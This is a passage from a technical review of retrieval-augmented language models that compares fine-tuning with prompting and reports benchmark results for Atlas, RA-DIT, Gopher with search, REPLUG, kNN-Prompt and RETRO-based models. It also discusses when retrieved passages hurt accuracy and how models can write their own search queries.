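| Miscellaneous general knowledge | 58.2 | 84.3 |
| Conceptual physics | 32.8 | 57.0 |
| Global facts | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| Elementary mathematics | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| Formal logic | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Moral scenarios | 24.7 | 26.6 |

These subjects are the extremes, and a subject's score can vary by as much as 20 points between five-shot runs. Even so, the model gained a lot in subjects where an encyclopedia or textbook might state the answer, and nothing in logic or arithmetic. This fits the hypothesis that a corpus can replace stored facts but not the ability to reason. The average over all 57 subjects combines both kinds of subject, so it is a poor test of either part of that hypothesis.

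### Are fine-tuning and prompting comparable?

Because Atlas updated its weights and the larger models did not, its advantage over them could come from fine-tuning instead of retrieval.

There is evidence that fine-tuning can give a small model such an advantage. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) started from T0, a version of T5 that other researchers had trained on many labelled tasks. They fine-tuned a small number of additional parameters on 20 to 70 examples of a new task. The fine-tuned model was significantly more accurate than prompted models, even one 16 times larger. The main tests involved skills that don't require retrieval, such as completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to. So beating GPT-3 with an 11-billion-parameter descendant of T5 is not, by itself, evidence that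 retrieval works.

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning and prompting more directly, using the same OPT models for both, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. With 16 examples, the two procedures worked about equally well on test data that resembled the examples. The researchers then used a harder test, designed to catch models that judge sentences by superficial features such as shared words. On one version, a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as a prompted one with 30 billion. Results varied greatly with the choice of examples, and when judging paraphrases, most models did no better than always giving the most common answer.

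Fine-tuning can therefore make up for a several-fold difference in size on classification tasks. Recalling facts is different, because the examples don't supply them. In the Atlas experiments, a closed-book T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 6.5 after fine-tuning on 64 questions. GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters had scored 13.2 from a prompt. The two results come from different versions of Natural Questions, but they give no sign that fine-tuning helps a closed-book model recall facts.

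This T5 seems to have been a weak baseline. On five-shot MMLU, the 770-million-parameter model scored about 29 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The gain from 6.5 to 45.0 is therefore probably larger than what retrieval would add to a better closed-book model. Compared with GPT-3's 13.2, the gain would still be about 30 points.

The objection is strongest where the margin is small, as with PaLM on Natural Questions and GPT-3 on MMLU. PaLM might have overtaken Atlas if its developers had fine-tuned it on the same 64 questions. The objection is much weaker for the comparison of 9.0 with 39.9, because both models had retrieval and the same fine-tuning. The broad conclusion about factual questions depends more on that comparison than on Atlas scoring higher than PaLM.

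Another weakness is that Izacard and colleagues reported repeated runs only for MMLU, where averaging over 57 subjects hides much of the variation. It is less clear how much the model's score on Natural Questions depends on which 64 questions it learns from.

### What later work changed

RA-DIT, a system from Meta, showed that a reader can be prepared without joint pre-training. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with Llama, a language model with 65 billion parameters, and an existing retriever, DRAGON+. They fine-tuned Llama on 20 labelled datasets, usually with a retrieved passage in front of the instruction. Some of these passages were unhelpful, so the model also had to learn when to ignore them. Separately, they trained the retriever's query encoder to favour passages that made Llama more likely to produce the correct answer.

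They then fine-tuned this model on eight tasks together, using 64 examples from each. It averaged 60.9, while Atlas, with a separate model for each task, averaged 56.8. Almost all of the lead came from AIDA (80.5 against 66.5) and T-REx (72.8 against 58.9), two tasks on which Atlas scored far lower with 64 examples than with full training. The systems were close on Natural Questions (43.5 against 42.4), and Atlas was ahead on TriviaQA (74.5 against 72.8).

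RA-DIT's reader was six times as large and had already been trained on labelled question-answering data, so this was a less strict few-shot test. But it confirms that a reader can first learn to use passages, then learn a new task from a few examples. It also shows that the first step can use labelled data from other kinds of tasks.

A large enough model may not need separate training to use retrieved passages. Lin and colleagues gave the original 65-billion-parameter Llama five examples in its prompt, along with passages retrieved by DRAGON+. It scored 42.3 on Natural Questions, compared with 31.6 without passages. Training Llama to use passages raised its average across six KILT tasks from 44.3 to 51.0 when the prompt had no examples, but with five examples the average fell from 56.6 to 55.8. Ordinary pre-training had apparently taught the model how to use a passage, and a few examples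 were enough to show it the task. The requirement found with Atlas is therefore best understood as applying to fairly small readers with the Fusion-in-Decoder design.

Training with passages may still be essential for small models. The smallest Qwen3 model that Wei and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse with documents in its prompt than without them. The 220-million-parameter Atlas, which was trained with passages, scored 27.0 on Natural Questions with 64 examples, almost matching Gopher's score. The tests are different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

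In the RA-DIT experiments, training only the query encoder again worked better than updating both encoders. But adapting the retriever improved results by only 0.6 points on average, much less than in Atlas. RA-DIT started with a stronger retriever, DRAGON+. Replacing Contriever with DRAGON+, without any fine-tuning, had raised the prompted Llama's average across ten tasks from 47.5 to 53.4.

Exam questions again benefited less than factual ones. With five examples in the prompt, retrieved passages raised Llama's MMLU score only from 63.4 to 64.4, but added almost 11 points on Natural Questions.

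Later work also suggests that the retriever and reader may not need to learn a task together. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 and Mistral readers of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two small retrievers, using training sets much larger than Atlas's 64 examples. The table shows average exact-match scores for the four combinations of reader and retriever.

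| Parts fine-tuned | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Retriever only | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Reader only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Both, independently | 29.3 | 40.6 |
| Both, jointly (RAG-Token) | 29.5 | 41.6 |

Joint training was hardly better than training each part alone, and on HotpotQA it took 49 hours instead of 27. As in the Atlas experiments, most of the improvement came from the reader, though some of it probably came from learning to give short answers that exact match accepts. The retriever made a larger difference on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects.

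Independent training is less suited to few-shot learning because the retriever needs questions with marked passages. Lawton and colleagues also tested a compromise that needs no marked passages. They trained the reader first, then used its predictions to train the retriever. This method scored 30.0 on HotpotQA and 41.0 on PopQA, about the same as joint training.

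## Does retrieval work when the examples are only in the prompt?

Atlas learned from its examples by changing its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts the examples in the prompt, beside the retrieved passages. In March 2022, five months before Meta released Atlas, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested this combination in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, using Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model pre-trained without retrieval.

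### Gopher with Google Search

The researchers sent each question to Google word for word, extracted the text of the top 20 pages and cut it into paragraphs of six sentences. They ranked the paragraphs by word matching and kept the best 50, which Gopher processed one at a time. Every prompt contained 15 worked examples, each with evidence, a question and an answer, followed by one retrieved paragraph and the new question. Using only one retrieved paragraph per prompt left room for the examples' evidence within Gopher's limit of 2,048 tokens. Putting the question before the evidence gave worse results on every dataset.

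Gopher generated four answers for each paragraph, so the system chose among 200 candidates. The simplest method is to choose the answer with the highest p(a|q,p), the probability of answer a given question q and paragraph p, but a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when given the wrong paragraph. For example, if the question asks for the UK's currency, Gopher might give "euro" a probability of 0.9 with a paragraph about Ireland and "pound" 0.8 with a paragraph about sterling, so the system would choose "euro".

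A better score also uses p(q|a,p), the probability of the question given the answer and the paragraph. A question about the UK fits the Irish paragraph badly. If its probability is 0.001 there and 0.01 with the sterling paragraph, the products are

euro: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009

pound: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008

and "pound" wins. The best score in the experiments combined several probabilities of this kind. The table compares it with the simple choice. The last column gives the results when the researchers supplied the correct evidence themselves. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that combine unrelated facts, such as whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater.

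| Test | No retrieval | Retrieval, most probable answer | Retrieval, combined score | Correct evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

Much of the gain came from reading many paragraphs. When Gopher wrote one answer from one paragraph, retrieval raised its score on Natural Questions only from 21.7 to 23.1. Choosing the right answer was also a bigger problem than finding it. For 85 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 50 paragraphs contained the answer. If Gopher had always picked the right paragraph and read it as well as it did when given the correct evidence, it would have scored about 52. By this rough estimate, search failures lowered the score by 9 points and wrong choices lowered it by 14.

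Izacard and colleagues later gave Atlas the same 15 examples and 50 passages per question. It scored 38.7, about the same as Gopher's best result of 38.4, with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. They count 50 passes through Gopher per question for the simple choice and 450 for the combined score. This overstates the computation for the combined score, because Lazaridou and colleagues computed the additional probabilities with a 7-billion-parameter model. But Lazaridou and colleagues chose the weights of the combined score using a tenth of the data, so 38.4 is not strictly a 15-example result.

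Smaller models benefited too. On Natural Questions, a model with a billion parameters and Google Search outperformed Gopher without search. On HotpotQA, doing so took a model with 7 billion parameters. On FEVER and StrategyQA, the smaller models without retrieval did little better than guessing, and only those with at least 7 billion parameters gained much from retrieval. Before 2022 it was unclear whether a small model could learn from a prompt even if a corpus held all the facts. These results suggest that it can when a passage states the answer, but that tasks requiring more reasoning still need a larger model.

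### Passages without any examples

The examples in Gopher's prompts showed the model how to answer from evidence. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested whether a model needs such examples. They gave three of Meta's original LLaMA models questions preceded by two passages retrieved by DPR, with no examples and no further training. The table gives exact-match scores.

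| LLaMA model | Natural Questions, no retrieval | Natural Questions, two passages | TriviaQA, no retrieval | TriviaQA, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.3 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| 13 billion | 12.0 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| 33 billion | 13.7 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 62.7 |

The smallest model with passages scored twice as high on Natural Questions as the largest without them. LLaMA was pre-trained without retrieval, so these results add to the evidence from the RA-DIT experiments that not every reader needs pre-training with retrieved passages, although Atlas's reader did. One possible reason for the difference is that LLaMA is larger than the version of Atlas that showed this need, but the input format may matter as much. LLaMA's prompt places a passage before the question, which resembles ordinary text, whereas Atlas uses Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes the passages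 separately.

Only the reader worked without examples, however, because DPR had learned from marked passages, some of them for Natural Questions.

Ram and colleagues also used the method to predict running text. The model predicts each token x_i from the retrieved passage R followed by the text so far:

p(x₁, …, x_n) = Π_i p( x_i | [R(x_<i); x_<i] )

They searched again after every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. A shorter query contains too little context, and a longer one gives too little weight to the most recent words. Frequent searches lowered perplexity but took a lot of computation, because the retrieved passage goes at the front of the prompt and the model has to recompute everything after it whenever the passage changes. BM25 worked better here than Contriever and two other embedding retrievers.

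Retrieval with BM25 lowered the perplexity of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on WikiText-103 from 20.0 to 16.6. In OPT, another family of open models, the 6.7-billion-parameter version with retrieval did about as well as the 66-billion-parameter version without it. But the perplexity of the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA fell only from 6.3 to 6.1. LLaMA had trained on Wikipedia, while GPT-2's developers had excluded it from the training text, so some of GPT-2's larger gain probably came from text that was new to it.

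### Fitting the retriever to a model nobody can change

If the language model is fixed, developers can still adapt the retriever to it. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, did this with models that OpenAI offered only as a service. Their system puts each retrieved passage d in front of the input x in a separate prompt, then averages the predictions for the next token y, as RAG-Token does:

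p(y|x) = Σ_d λ(d,x) · p(y|d,x), where λ(d,x) = exp s(d,x) / Σ_d′ exp s(d′,x)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the input, which cannot exceed 1, so the weights are nearly equal. Two passages with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 get weights of 0.55 and 0.45, even if the second is much less relevant. Averaging reduces the influence of any single passage, whether it is helpful or harmful.

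To train the retriever, Shi and colleagues took 800,000 stretches of text from the Pile, cut each in half, and used the first half as the query. For each of the top 20 passages retrieved, Curie, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, computed the probability of the second half given the passage and the first half. Training then shifted the retriever's probabilities towards the passages that made the second half most probable, much as perplexity distillation does in Atlas. This requires no labels and no access to the language model's weights, but the service has to return the probability of a given text.

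They then used the retriever to supply Wikipedia passages to Codex, a different OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The prompts contained 16 examples for the question-answering tests and five for MMLU.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex without retrieval | 40.6 | 73.6 | 68.3 |
| With Contriever, unchanged | 44.7 | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| With Contriever, tuned with Curie | 45.5 | 77.3 | 71.8 |

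Most of the gain came from adding retrieved passages to the prompt. Tuning the retriever added less than a point on each test, though the retriever tuned with Curie also worked with Codex. Averaging over ten prompts also made little difference, since Codex scored 44.2 on Natural Questions with ten Contriever passages in a single prompt.

Shi and colleagues compare their 45.5 with Atlas's 42.4 and report a new best few-shot result. But they used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, and Atlas scored 45.1 with a copy from that month. The two systems therefore perform about equally well on this test, and Codex has 16 times as many parameters as Atlas.

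On MMLU, the tuned system gained 3.0 points in the social sciences and 1.1 in science and mathematics. Shi and colleagues suggest that retrieval may improve problem-solving, but the 1.1-point gain is weak evidence for that because science exams also include questions that only require knowing a fact.

### Neighbours as evidence for a label

Many few-shot tasks, such as classification, are not questions with short factual answers. A system can turn classification into text prediction by adding a phrase such as "It was" after a film review, then comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the next word. *kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) applied kNN-LM to nine tasks of this kind, including judging reviews, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence implies another. It used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a datastore of 465 million tokens,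 neither of which required training with retrieval.

Plain kNN-LM raised average accuracy only from 56.2 to 56.6 per cent. In more than half of cases, none of the retrieved neighbours was followed by a label word, so they added no evidence for any label. For example, a neighbour followed by "silly" is evidence of a bad review, but kNN-LM doesn't count it towards either "great" or "terrible".

The researchers made two changes. They let each label word stand for a group of similar words, so that "silly" counted towards "terrible". The share of cases in which a label got some probability from the neighbours rose to 78 per cent. They also corrected for words that are common after the phrase whatever the review says:

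score(v) = p(v | review, "It was") / p(v | "It was")

Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.04 after a certain review and "terrible" 0.01, but gives them 0.05 and 0.005 after "It was" alone. The scores are 0.8 and 2, so the system classifies the review as negative. Shi and colleagues tested every combination of the changes:

| | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 56.2 | 56.6 |
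| Groups of words | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| Correction for common words | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| Both changes | 67.1 | 69.6 |

The full system scores 13.4 points higher than GPT-2 alone, but retrieval contributes only 2.5 of those points when it is added last. The rest come from a better way of reading the model's predictions.

A small experiment tested three of the tasks with four examples in the prompt. The full system beat GPT-2 by 0.4 to 1.2 points, which is no more than the results varied between different sets of four examples. The system did better without examples on two of the tasks, including customer reviews, where it scored 84.3 without them and 80.5 with them. This is weak evidence that neighbours help a model learn from examples. Wei and colleagues trained a network to imitate kNN-LM's search and report that it remains effective when the prompt contains examples.

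### What does pre-training with retrieval add?

An unchanged model can use retrieved passages, but a model pre-trained with retrieval might use them better. Atlas is a poor test of this because its design does not suit prompts with many examples. Its encoder processes the whole input again for each passage, so with 20 examples and 40 passages, it would encode each example 40 times.

RAVEN (Huang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the same kind of encoder–decoder to in-context learning. It adds training on continuing a text, which is closer to what a prompt requires than filling gaps. Its prompting method, Fusion-in-Context, pairs different examples with different passages, so the decoder can draw on more examples than would fit beside any one passage. *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) reports that, without any examples, RAVEN scored 29.6 on Natural Questions and 65.7 on TriviaQA,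 against 26.7 and 56.9 for Atlas, both with 11 billion parameters. Although RAVEN was pre-trained with retrieval, its score on Natural Questions is close to what LLaMA reached with DPR's passages and no retrieval in pre-training.

These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of pre-training. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) provides a closer comparison. Wang, Ping and colleagues rebuilt RETRO in four sizes, up to 9.5 billion parameters, and trained ordinary GPT models with the same main network, on the same text and for the same number of steps.

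RETRO predicted text much better than GPT. At 1.5 billion parameters, its perplexity was 8.10 and GPT's was 10.18. But its average accuracy on nine tasks without examples was only 0.7 points higher (55.0 against 54.3), and at the other sizes the difference was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. For question answering, Wang and colleagues modified RETRO to create RETRO++, which puts the best passage in the prompt and the others in the separate encoder. They compared it with a GPT model that had a retrieved passage in its prompt. Both then received instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many kinds of requests paired with good responses. The table gives scores on Natural Questions without examples.

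| | GPT with retrieval | RETRO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 24.4 | 25.9 |
| After instruction tuning | 29.8 | 31.2 |

Pre-training with retrieval added about 1.5 points, while instruction tuning added more than 5. The 1.5-point figure may be too high, because RETRO++ could also use the passages in its encoder. Pre-training RETRO took about 25 per cent more processor time than pre-training GPT.

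InstructRetro reduced the computation needed for training by adding retrieval late. It started with a 43-billion-parameter GPT model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, added RETRO's components and trained the model on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval. This took only 2.58 per cent more processor time than training on all 1.2 trillion tokens without retrieval. InstructRetro then applied instruction tuning with RETRO's separate encoder switched off, because neighbours from the pre-training text would have matched the instructions poorly.

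In the tests, both models' prompts contained the relevant text but no examples. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, this text was five retrieved passages. The other datasets come with their own texts. The scores are exact match for the first two rows and F1, which gives partial credit, for the rest.

| Test | No retrieval in pre-training | Retrieval in pre-training, encoder removed |
|---|---|---|
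| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 60.0 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.8 |

The gains are largest where the dataset supplies the text, and there is hardly any gain on TriviaQA. Pre-training with retrieval therefore seems to have improved the model's reading comprehension in general. The version without RETRO's encoder did slightly better than the complete one on all of these tests, so the skill must be in the main network's weights. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement on every reading test.

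*In-context Pretraining* (2023) provides similar evidence. It keeps the model and training objective the same and only reorders the training documents so that related ones follow each other. Models trained this way did better at in-context learning, reading comprehension and retrieval augmentation. Practice with related texts may therefore provide much of the benefit, whether or not the model has a retriever.

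For the large GPT models, pre-training with retrieval added only 1 to 2 points on Natural Questions, far less than it had for Atlas.

### When passages do harm

Adding text to a prompt can also make a model worse. When Shi and colleagues replaced REPLUG's passages with random ones, GPT-3 Curie predicted text less well. Wang and colleagues put the best neighbour from RETRO's database before the input to their ordinary GPT models, and accuracy on tasks given without examples dropped to around 24.5 per cent. They suspect that the neighbours were often irrelevant and that GPT relied too heavily on them.

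That explanation is plausible. Earlier text in ordinary documents is usually relevant to what follows, so pre-training rarely teaches a model to ignore it. But 24.5 per cent is below the average score for random guessing across their nine tasks, over half of which have two options. Irrelevant text should at worst reduce a model to guessing, so the inserted text probably also disrupted the format of the task. Ram and colleagues' results with LLaMA show that passages placed before a question need not have this effect when the retriever suits the questions.

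Adding paragraphs gives the model more chances to find the answer but also to be misled. When Lazaridou and colleagues chose the answer with the highest probability, accuracy on Natural Questions first rose with the number of paragraphs and then fell. They suggest that the model sometimes gives a wrong answer a high probability just because it appears in the paragraph. When the scores also accounted for how well the paragraph matched the question, adding paragraphs continued to help.

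Another remedy is to choose better passages before the model reads them. Ram and colleagues had a language model re-rank BM25's top 16 passages. Because the next words are unknown, the model scored each passage by how probable it made the last 16 tokens already written, and the system kept the passage with the highest score. For the smallest GPT-2, this reduced perplexity on WikiText-103 from 29.6 to 28.6. Perplexity fell to 26.8 when a small network, trained to predict which passage would help, did the re-ranking instead. The smallest GPT-2 could also re-rank passages for the largest almost as well as the largest could for itself, so this step can take fairly little compute.

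Developers can also train the reader to cope with bad passages, as RA-DIT's developers did by including unhelpful passages in the fine-tuning data. Examples in a prompt could in principle teach the same thing. Lazaridou and colleagues' worked examples contained only correct evidence, so they didn't show Gopher what to do with a useless paragraph. *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning* (2024) takes up the idea of using examples in the prompt to make models more robust.

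Relevance matters, but so does the database's effect on toxicity. When Wang and colleagues tested RETRO on prompts that can lead to offensive text, the estimated probability of a toxic continuation was 37 per cent for GPT and 39 to 40 per cent for RETRO with its usual database. RETRO's figure fell to 35 per cent with Wikipedia as the database. Filtering the retrieved neighbours for toxicity made little further difference.

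### Models that write their own searches

Using the question itself as the search query works badly when the answer requires several steps. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments, the 50 retrieved paragraphs contained the answer to 85 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions but only 55.5 per cent from HotpotQA. One HotpotQA question asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the man who was emperor of Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. A person would look up the mother and the emperor separately. Lazaridou and colleagues expected models could learn to break such questions into simpler searches.

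WebGPT learned to write its own queries from human demonstrations. More recent search agents can learn by trial and error. For example, the three that Khan and Bhuyan tested in 2026 were trained with rewards for correct answers. The citation errors that Onweller and colleagues found suggest that keeping track of what each source contains after many searches is now a harder problem for such agents than learning to use retrieval.

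Training also now does much of what examples in the prompt used to do. In the RA-DIT experiments, adding five examples to the prompt raised the original Llama's average score on six KILT tasks by 12.3 points. After the model was fine-tuned with retrieved passages, the gain from examples was only 4.8 points. By 2026, most of the models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed a supplied sentence almost every time without any examples.

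None of these experiments measures how much examples help a current model that runs its own searches. Examples probably matter most when the task depends on conventions the model can't learn from training or find by searching, such as the categories a particular company uses to sort complaints. Examples that demonstrate the search itself make the prompt much longer, because each would have to include the queries and the pages that came back, which can take up thousands of tokens. A model that learned to search during training needs only the question.
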